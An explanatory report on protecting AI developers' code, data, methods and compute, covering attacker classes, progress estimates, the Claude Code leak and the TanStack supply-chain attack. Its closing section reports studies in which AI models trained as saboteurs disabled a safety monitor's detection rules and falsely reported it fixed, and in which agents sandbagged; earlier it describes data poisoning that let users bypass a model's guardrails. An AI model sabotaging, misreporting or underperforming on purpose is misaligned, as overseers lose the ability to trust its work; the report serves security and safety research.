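# Securing the source code, training data, algorithmic insights and computing power behind AI systems

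## What an AI developer has to protect

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Its most discussed secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer stores them as a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Making that file takes four other things, which an attacker can also steal, corrupt or cut off. Source code is the human-readable programs that prepare data and train, test and serve models, plus their configuration files. Training data is everything a model learns from. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, written down or not. Compute is the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run models.

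### From raw data to a running model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of what researchers know about general-purpose AI, divides development into six stages: collecting and curating data, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring with updates. The stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

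Development starts with training data. In a published summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, dates its web crawling for the model from March 2024 to July 2026. For Claude Fable 5, it lists public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Staff and outside data workers then clean the material, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that methods of curating pre-training data greatly affect what a system can do and how it tends to behave. By the time a developer has a finished dataset on its servers, much of the content has passed through websites, data vendors and contractors that it does not control.

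AI developers use source code throughout, from filtering the training data to running the model that answers users. The code is stored in shared repositories and on the hard drives of the people who write it. Much of it comes from outside the company, because training software relies on many packages written by other people.

In pre-training, the code feeds the model billions or trillions of examples on a large cluster of computers. The model is a network of simple processing nodes. Each time it makes a mistake, the training program slightly adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between nodes. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is therefore the component with the most obvious physical location, though the chips aren't always on the developer's premises, because some companies rent machines from a provider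 instead of using their own.

Algorithmic insights are the know-how developers use to build, train and run models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by when they apply. Some improve a model before or during training, such as a new architecture (the layout of the network) or a better way of cleaning data at scale. Others apply after pre-training, and a third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or makes better use of its running time. The same know-how appears in code, design documents, chat messages and slides for management, and some of it exists only in the heads of a few researchers.

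Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training refines. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The rewards may come from human judgements, or from automatic checks where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and programming. Post-training requires new training data and a great deal of human labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A thief seeking the newest methods would therefore look at these later stages as well as pre-training.

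Finally, the developer loads the weights onto servers and adds an interface, content filters and connections to other software. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. The developer then uses feedback from users to make further improvements.

### Three kinds of loss

Security specialists classify harm to information by which of three aims it undermines. NIST, the US standards agency, takes its definitions of these aims from federal law. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. Availability means timely and reliable access for those entitled to it. Each of the four components can lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

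| Component | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Intruders copy a private repository | An intruder slips a hidden flaw into a training program | An attacker locks or deletes the repository |
| Training data | A rival obtains examples that the developer paid experts to write | Someone plants malicious text where the developer's crawler will find it | A supplier withdraws a dataset |
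| Algorithmic insights | A researcher describes a training method at a party | Falsified test results lead a team to adopt a worse method | The only engineer who understands a method leaves |
| Compute | Another customer on a shared cloud server infers what a job is doing | Altered chip firmware corrupts calculations | A denial-of-service attack stops a data centre |

Some of these have already happened, while others, such as the falsified test results, are only illustrations. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who in 2025 put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety guardrails.

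Banerjee and Aarne argue that the three aims get very unequal attention. Companies already have a strong reason to keep their systems running, because outages cost revenue and annoy customers. Secrecy has received some attention, mainly through work on weights, but they think government and industry have both given integrity too little. Their point about availability seems right for a service that customers pay for. It is less clear that commercial pressure protects a training run that a saboteur quietly slows down, since no customer would notice.

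### Why security work began with the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the study that shaped most of this discussion, covers only weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights file. It gave two reasons for limiting the study to weights, one about risk and one about feasibility.

The risk-based argument for protecting weights is that they combine the results of everything else that goes into a model. Training them takes compute, for which RAND cited reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also takes algorithmic improvements and training data, rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4. A thief with only the data would still lack the compute and algorithms for training. With the weights, the thief would need only the architecture, which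 may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and the compute to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work, said that a developer's safeguards against misuse don't help once a model is stolen. The developer can monitor what its customers do with the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can run it where the developer cannot see it and train the refusals away.

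The feasibility argument is that weights are easier to guard than the other components. The file runs to terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block. Most people who use the weights do not need to read the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere, and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial vendors, so the developer has less exclusive control over it.

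In the interview, Nevo calculated how the number of people who know a secret affects the risk of a leak. If 50 employees can read a secret in full, and the company is 98 per cent confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. The calculation is simplified because it treats each employee's honesty as independent of everyone else's, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises as more people have access. A company can cut the number of people who have full access to weights, but it has much less room to do so with a design that its engineers work on every day.

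The argument from risk gives a reason to think that weights matter most, at least to an attacker who wants a working model at once. The argument from feasibility is only a reason to start with the weights, because effort spent there gives more protection. It would hold even if the other components were worth just as much. RAND described architecture, training data and source code as important to the security of an AI system but left them outside the study's scope, along with integrity and availability.

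In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, training data around 2017 and model weights more recently, and so produce lopsided rules. RAND has since moved on to algorithmic insights with a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026.

### Five classes of attacker

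Whether a component is secure depends on who is trying to get it. RAND's 2024 study sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and the 2026 study kept those classes. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time and budget | What they start with | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
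| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks, $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or insiders | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
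| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can appear in more than one row. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few they consider most important. Each class includes the abilities of those below it.

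OC3 includes both a ten-person criminal gang and a single unhappy researcher, who may have no hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The scale's budgets understate what states can do, because an agency that has already paid for its tools can reuse them on a new target at a small fraction of the original cost.

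RAND defined five weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, each meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. The standard is weaker for WSL5, which requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. The 2026 study adds a parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

### Where the components overlap

In practice, the four components overlap. The clearest example is a training recipe, the set of choices a team makes to turn data into a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a recipe can exist simultaneously in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. A thief can copy the repository, take the document or get a developer to talk, and blocking one of these routes leaves the other two open. They therefore don't match particular kinds of insight with particular controls.

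Data cleaning also spans several categories. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of algorithmic insights includes a new method of cleaning data at scale but excludes raw datasets. The program that applies the method is source code, and the cleaned dataset it produces is training data. Losing one of these can expose another. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers breaking into an AI company and working out how its data filters operate. The officers then flood public code repositories with material designed to pass those filters, and the company collects it for its next training run. In this fictional scenario, a loss of confidentiality in an insight leads to a loss of integrity in the data.

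Studies classify architecture differently. RAND listed it as a separate component in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new architectural designs among algorithmic insights. Sherman counts architecture as one of seven "data components" of AI, alongside training data, testing data, models, weights and two kinds of software interface. The label matters little as long as a reader comparing two studies checks what each one includes. The design itself fits most naturally under algorithmic insights, and the file that implements it under source code.

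Tasks with automatic grading are harder to classify. In a programming exercise for a model, the question looks like data, and the program that runs and marks the model's answer looks like code. This report counts both as training data because the model learns from both, even though an intruder might well find them in a code repository. Chip firmware, the low-level software built into a processor, is code, but this report counts it as compute because it arrives with the hardware and fails with it. Nevo singled it out as a weak point because, by his account, the firmware on the graphics processors that run AI usually goes unaudited.

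Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude public knowledge from the list unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. Backpropagation, for example, the standard method of working out how each weight should change after a mistake, is explained in textbooks, so it cannot be stolen.

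## What a thief gains from each component

The case for protecting more than the weights depends on what a thief could do with everything else. For algorithmic insights, the argument has five premises:

1. Much of the improvement in AI models comes from better methods as well as from more chips.
2. Leading developers have methods that their rivals lack.
3. A rival that stole those methods could use them.
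4. The rival would not soon have had them anyway.
5. Guarding the weights does not guard the methods.

If all five premises are true, a developer that secures only its weights leaves something valuable exposed. Securing the weights clearly doesn't protect the methods, because a training recipe also exists outside the weights file. The other four premises are empirical. Researchers have often measured how much improved methods contribute, but there is much less evidence on how long a rival would take to find those methods on its own. Code, data and compute need somewhat different arguments, because a thief uses them differently.

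### What a thief can do with each one

Stolen weights give a thief one working model, which becomes outdated as the developer trains newer ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen insight gives a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in every model they train afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who stole that technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained later.

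That advantage depends on having chips, data and engineers. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to someone who has them. A thief who steals a weights file can also learn some of the methods behind it.

Stolen source code saves engineering time because it contains working methods and the settings they depend on. Patel and Han (2026) illustrate this saving in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, where they trained small models using published recipes from 2019 to 2025. For most recipes, they had to test three model sizes and two ratios of data to model size to find a good learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. They skipped this search for OLMo-2 because its developer, the research institute Ai2, had published tuned values. A frontier developer's configuration files contain the same sort of values for far more expensive runs.

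Code also helps an attacker who wants to do damage. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on defending AI companies against states, warned that leaked secrets expose a company to better-informed sabotage.

A thief who steals training data avoids the cost of collecting it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. The data may also improve the thief's models. Comparing 2019 with 2025, Patel and Han found that better datasets cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, against 3.7 for better model recipes. The two gains were mostly independent, so a thief could probably combine stolen data with its own recipe. However, the experiment used small models and public datasets, most of which were different selections from the same archive of web pages.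 It didn't test the examples that companies commission from experts.

Compute is the exception, because nobody can copy processing time. An intruder can use the owner's chips, steal them or stop the owner from using them. An intruder who uses the chips benefits only until the owner notices and cuts off access.

### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually measure an improvement in methods by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its efficiency gain is two. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain, so a developer with 1,000 chips and the new method has the effective compute of 2,000 chips running the old one.

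The best-known measurement is now a historical one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error, L, to its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues let N and D grow exponentially over time, as if each year's new methods enlarged every model and dataset without using more compute. They estimated the rate of that growth by fitting the equation to the models. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extra physical compute contributed more to the improvement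 over those years than better methods did.

The calculation covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but stealing methods makes sense only if some developers have better ones. Ho has since called that assumption clearly false in the Epoch AI article. He also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting it could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

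### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices instead of training records. From April 2024 to November 2025, they tracked the cost of running models that reached a given benchmark score. To exclude changes in profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can run. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, the cost fell to about a third each year, halving every seven and a half months.

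*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists this figure alongside the eight-month estimate from Ho and colleagues and a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ho and colleagues measured the training of models up to 2023, whereas the price study measured the cost of running later models.

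A more serious challenge comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the individual innovations behind the trend. They removed improvements from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes introduced since the LSTM, an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings.

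They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extended to 2023 training budgets, their results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier work. Two innovations, the move to the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data, accounted for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since no LSTM in the experiments used more than about a hundred-thousandth of a 2023 frontier compute budget.

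If this is right, small developers gain much less from new methods than large ones do. The measured gain also depends heavily on the baseline. In one example, a series of modern models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. A would-be thief already has the transformer, so the right baseline for stolen methods is whatever the thief currently uses.

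Other estimates are further apart. Patel and Han found only a 1.57-fold gain a year from recipes and data together, and warned that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reported gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the trends. It looked at the models that matched earlier capabilities with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many people think both used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods, which would make later models look unusually efficient.

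Sparse data can produce absurd estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a careless comparison of individual models could imply a gain of about 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 log points), with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

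Almost all the estimates imply rapid improvement, which supports the premise that methods matter, but they vary too widely for a reliable estimate of how much a particular theft would be worth.

### What a nine-month lead is worth

Suppose that a developer is nine months ahead of a rival in methods, and that the rival steals all of them. The theft multiplies the rival's effective compute by

2^(lead ÷ halving time).

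With a halving time of eight months, that is 2^(9/8), or about 2.2. A training run that costs the rival $100 million would then do the work of a $218 million run with its old methods. The result varies widely with the estimate used:

| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Halving time | Value of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 18 months | 1.4× |
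| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 11 months | 1.7× |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.0× |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 2.2× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of running open models | 3× | 7.6 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10× | 3.6 months | 5.6× |
| MIRI | Followers catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 3 to 2 months | 8× to 22× |

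If Whitfill's correction applied in full, the halving time would be about six years and the stolen lead would be worth only 9 per cent more compute.

The time a thief saves by stealing algorithmic insights depends on how fast it makes its own discoveries. A rival that halves its compute needs every 16 months would take 18 months to close a lead of 9/8 of a halving, while one that halves them every four months would take four and a half. If the faster rival spent three months adapting the stolen methods to its own systems, the theft would save it about six weeks. This assumes that the thief would otherwise have discovered the same methods next. A thief that moves its researchers on to new problems could keep some of the benefit for longer.

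A thief's gain also depends on its own compute. Theft raises a rival with half the victim's chips from 23 per cent of the victim's effective compute to 50 per cent. A rival with twice as many chips goes from 92 per cent to 200 per cent, and so overtakes the victim. A group with a hundredth of the chips goes from about 0.5 per cent to only 1 per cent. Its gain may be even smaller, because methods that work best at large scale would help a small group less.

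So the theft is worth a lot only to a thief that has many chips and would have been slow to find the methods itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also say that the benefit depends on the recipient's resources, but they don't estimate by how much.

### Rediscovery, publication and skill

The calculation assumes the whole lead is secret, but much of the historical progress was public, including the transformer and the better division of compute. The nine months in the example must therefore mean nine months of unpublished progress, and an industry-wide trend gives only a rough idea of how fast unpublished methods improve. Researchers also published reinforcement learning from human feedback, so an early thief would have had exclusive use of it only until the paper came out.

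A stolen secret may also lose its value because a newer method replaces it or other people find it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. MIRI's catch-up figures, if anywhere near correct, suggest the shorter end of that range. But they don't show how followers caught up, since independent discovery, published papers, new hires and leaks would all produce the same trend.

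Recent progress at the leading companies may be changing how much a lead in algorithms is worth. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported on an assessment of Anthropic's research published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI assistance. If efficiency had accelerated by the same factor, an eight-month halving time would fall to about four months and a nine-month lead would be worth 4.4 times the compute. This is only an illustration, because benchmark scores don't convert directly into compute savings. Faster progress would also make any particular method obsolete sooner.

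Anthropic appears to think its know-how would help others. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had removed details of what drives the speed-up in AI development from METR's report. He cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of giving others "a roadmap." A company has an obvious interest in saying this, but McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, which is a real drawback for a company that invited outside scrutiny.

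A written method can be hard to use without practical skill. When Patel and Han implemented the published GPT-3 recipe, training was unstable on one of their datasets. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers with one older training algorithm when processing more than 128 examples at a time. Stolen source code and configuration files would solve some of these problems, but they would help less with a fault that appears only on the thief's own chips.

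Patel and Han argue that model research has mainly made very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. Compute multipliers measure efficiency, so they could understate how much those fixes would help a thief planning a run at that scale.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of methods making up for limited hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks, and public reports suggest that it trained them with roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for V3's final training run. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, and put its total server spending at about $1.6 billion.

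These figures, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare, measure different things. DeepSeek said its number left out earlier research and experiments. The SemiAnalysis estimate covers equipment the company could use for many models. Both could be correct, and neither is the full cost of developing V3. Someone who stole the finished recipe could avoid much of the earlier experimentation, so the $5.6 million is closer to what a thief would spend on compute than to what DeepSeek spent on it. The thief would still need a suitable cluster and people who could run it.

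DeepSeek's success supports the premise that good methods can offset a shortage of chips, but it is weaker evidence that stealing those methods is valuable. Some of its gains came from its own innovations, which shows that a capable rival may not need to steal methods. Others came from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. DeepSeek also published technical reports, which gave competitors some of its know-how for free.

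It is also unclear how much of the saving came from new algorithms. Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3 does not look radically different from GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although tenfold annual progress would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency. He thinks better data explains much of the difference. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, generally agrees that data is important, but sees DeepSeek's redesign of attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to each other, as one sign that architecture has begun to matter more again.

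### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, imagines how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Its supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how well companies would protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. The estimates are Dean's judgement, informed in part by anonymous polls at security workshops.

Dean defined a successful theft of secrets as taking 1 kilobyte from the most important 10 kilobytes of a month's information. Stealing the weights would mean moving about 2 terabytes, or two billion times as much, though the forecast describes the difference as around a million-fold. Dean expected about 2,000 employees at the leading American company to have broad access to its secrets through 2026, and 1 per cent of such people, which would be 20, to be leaking them at the peak that year. Dean thought even an amateur might get important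 insights by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

The forecast was that American companies would protect their weights at WSL2 until 2026, when they would reach WSL3. China would steal the most advanced American model in early 2027. The companies would not be able to protect their secrets against the most capable states until 2028.

The evidence so far fits Dean's low starting point. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were completing the second level and moving towards the third. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists reported that many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. Neither source shows whether companies reached WSL3 later in 2026, and the predicted date of the weight theft has not yet arrived. The forecast may have underestimated the pace of research. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards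 Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

The forecast also leaves the value of stolen insights unclear. It assumes very weak protection for secrets through 2026, yet China remains about six months behind until it steals the weights. Leaked methods may be keeping the gap that small, or they may be of little use without the finished model. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the compute, which a rival with enough chips could make up without stealing anything.

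## Source code: theft, leaks and tampering

A frontier developer's repositories contain much of its know-how, ordinary software that a rival could write for itself, and passwords that engineers have left in configuration files. A thief would want some parts far more than others, and a saboteur might target different parts.

| Part of the code | What it does | What a reader could learn | What a saboteur could do |
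|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipelines | Collect, filter and mix training data | Filtering rules and data mixtures | Let harmful material through |
| Training and reinforcement learning code | Trains the model and rewards good outputs | The training recipe, with its tuned settings | Weaken a run or change what it rewards |
| Evaluation and monitoring code | Tests models and watches their behaviour | Which problems the developer looks for | Hide a dangerous ability, or make a poor method look good |
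| Serving software | Runs finished models for users | Ways of cutting running costs | Expose conversations or switch off filters |
| Agent tools | Let a model read files and run commands | Product design and permission rules | Reach customers' computers |
| Build scripts, passwords and keys | Turn code into released software and open other systems | Ways into those systems | Release altered software under the developer's name |

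Data pipelines and training code contain the most valuable insights, while agent tools are much less secret. OpenAI and Google publish the code of their harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and lets it act on a computer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared five harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, by tracing each subsystem to its source files.

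### Reading code and changing it

A developer can't undo the copying of its code, but it can reverse an unauthorised change. The damage from that change grows until the developer finds and reverses it.

Theft of training code is probably worse than tampering when the thief is a well-equipped rival. Tampering is worse when the attacker mainly wants to slow the developer down, or when the altered code shapes how a widely used model behaves. Tampering with evaluation and monitoring code is worse than stealing it in nearly every case. A rival gains little by reading a company's safety tests, but a company that trusts falsified results might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

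Even read-only access to a repository can lead to tampering, because the code may contain a password that lets an intruder change things elsewhere.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic distributed its coding agent, Claude Code, through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Before a release, a build tool compresses the readable code into a form that computers can run but people struggle to follow. A source map is a debugging file used to convert the compressed code back into the readable version.

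On 31 March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly included a 59.8-megabyte source map in a software release, version 2.1.88, VentureBeat reported. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, found it and posted a link on X before dawn, US Eastern time. Anyone could then download the code, which ran to about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files.

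Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. A security researcher quoted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards failed to catch the file, even though an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. A simple check that stops the build if it finds any file not on a list of those allowed in the release would have helped.

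The leaked code showed how the harness works. *Inside Claude Code* describes more than 40 tools with separate permission checks and a memory system with three tiers: a short index that is always in the model's context, detailed notes that the model opens only when it needs them, and old transcripts that it can search without reloading. The code also contained unreleased features, including an agent that keeps working in the background, and comments on a model codenamed Capybara. Capybara's eighth version made false claims 29 to 30 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent in the fourth.

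The leak did not include model weights, customer data or credentials. It also did not include the training code, because the leaked files belonged to the command-line tool.

VentureBeat called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage" of intellectual property. Axios' view, that it would not ruin Anthropic but gave competitors a free engineering education, seems more accurate. Outsiders had already reverse-engineered parts of the tool, and rivals publish comparable code. *Harness Engineering* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex had since adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its terms for hooks, which run users' own commands when the agent acts. Users can see both without the source code, so this is poor evidence that OpenAI drew on the leak. The unreleased plans and error rates were probably a greater loss. Attackers could also study more than 2,500 lines of code that check commands before the agent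 runs them.

Anthropic withdrew the package, but by then developers had copied the code more than 40,000 times. HKU's *Claude's code* (2026) reports that one post linking to it was viewed over 29 million times. Anthropic then sent GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a takedown notice under US copyright law. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, including at least one that contained no leaked code. Companies have no remedy for leaked code equivalent to replacing a leaked password, which can be done within minutes. A takedown removes public copies from a site that cooperates, but it doesn't affect copies on private hard drives and is poorly suited to rewritten versions, one of which spread rapidly on GitHub. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* found the code still online in various forms.

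### The TanStack attack and OpenAI

TanStack is a family of free packages for building web applications. In May 2026, an attacker used TanStack's own release system to publish infected versions. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote an account of the attack the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It went as follows:

1. The attacker copied TanStack's repository and added malicious code under the invented author name "claude". On 11 May the attacker offered the change to TanStack as a pull request, the usual way for outsiders to propose code.
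2. An automatic job that measured package sizes ran the proposed code straight away, before any maintainer had approved it.
3. The code planted files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different build jobs shared to save time. The attacker then emptied the pull request and closed it.
4. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, legitimate change. This started the release job, which loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's files.
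5. Those files took a short-lived publishing token from the job's memory and used it to send 84 malicious versions of 42 packages to npm.

Installing an infected version started a program that searched the machine for cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and login keys. It also tried to infect any packages the victim maintained. An outside researcher raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the first release. The wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, affected more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral, according to SLSA (2026), which sets standards for recording how software was built.

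The attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could access and took "limited credential material". The company found no evidence that the attacker had reached user data or production systems, compromised its intellectual property or altered its software.

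But the repositories did contain the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. Computers use these certificates to check who made an app, so a thief could have tried to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates, arranged to block new approvals of apps signed with the old macOS certificate, and gave Mac users until 12 June to update.

OpenAI didn't name the repositories, so outsiders can't tell how close the malware came to the training code. The malware searched for credentials, but an intruder who wanted code could presumably have used the same access to copy whatever the two employees could read. After an attack in March on axios, a popular software package, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that reject very new packages, but the two employees' devices had not yet received them.

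Malware stole credentials from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company replaced the credentials it knew were stolen but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). Three days later, someone used that credential to copy every repository and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

Checking whether the intruder had altered the code took much more effort than stealing it. Grafana scanned 1,200 repositories, carried out 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository and froze non-critical changes for eight days. According to its timeline, staff found and reversed malicious changes made through an automated account. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public repositories or in the production code that it delivers to users. A frontier developer would have to search its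 training code in the same way, and malicious changes are harder to recognise there.

### Sabotage that looks like an ordinary bug

A faulty training program can still produce a working model that is slightly worse than it should be. Researchers expect many new ideas to fail, so when a promising method disappoints, they tend to blame the method. Repeating a large run to check would be too expensive. Faults in evaluation code are even harder to notice because they affect the measurements that would normally reveal a problem.

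Most recent experiments on detecting such sabotage use AI models as the saboteurs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur disabled the monitor's detection rules and reported the problem fixed.

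The experimenters gave a human auditor two hours to tell these three models from two benign ones. An automated auditor had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts, with scores and summaries. The human identified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's overall reports identified only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but it then averaged their scores with those of thousands of others, which hid the evidence. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. This result is encouraging for detecting blatant sabotage, but a saboteur that made only small, deniable mistakes would leave less evidence.

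Ward and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, tested monitors on AI agents doing machine-learning research. The monitors could detect sabotaged code, and combining several monitors' judgements worked well. Sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability, was harder to detect. Ward and colleagues concluded that monitoring may still be too unreliable where the stakes are high.

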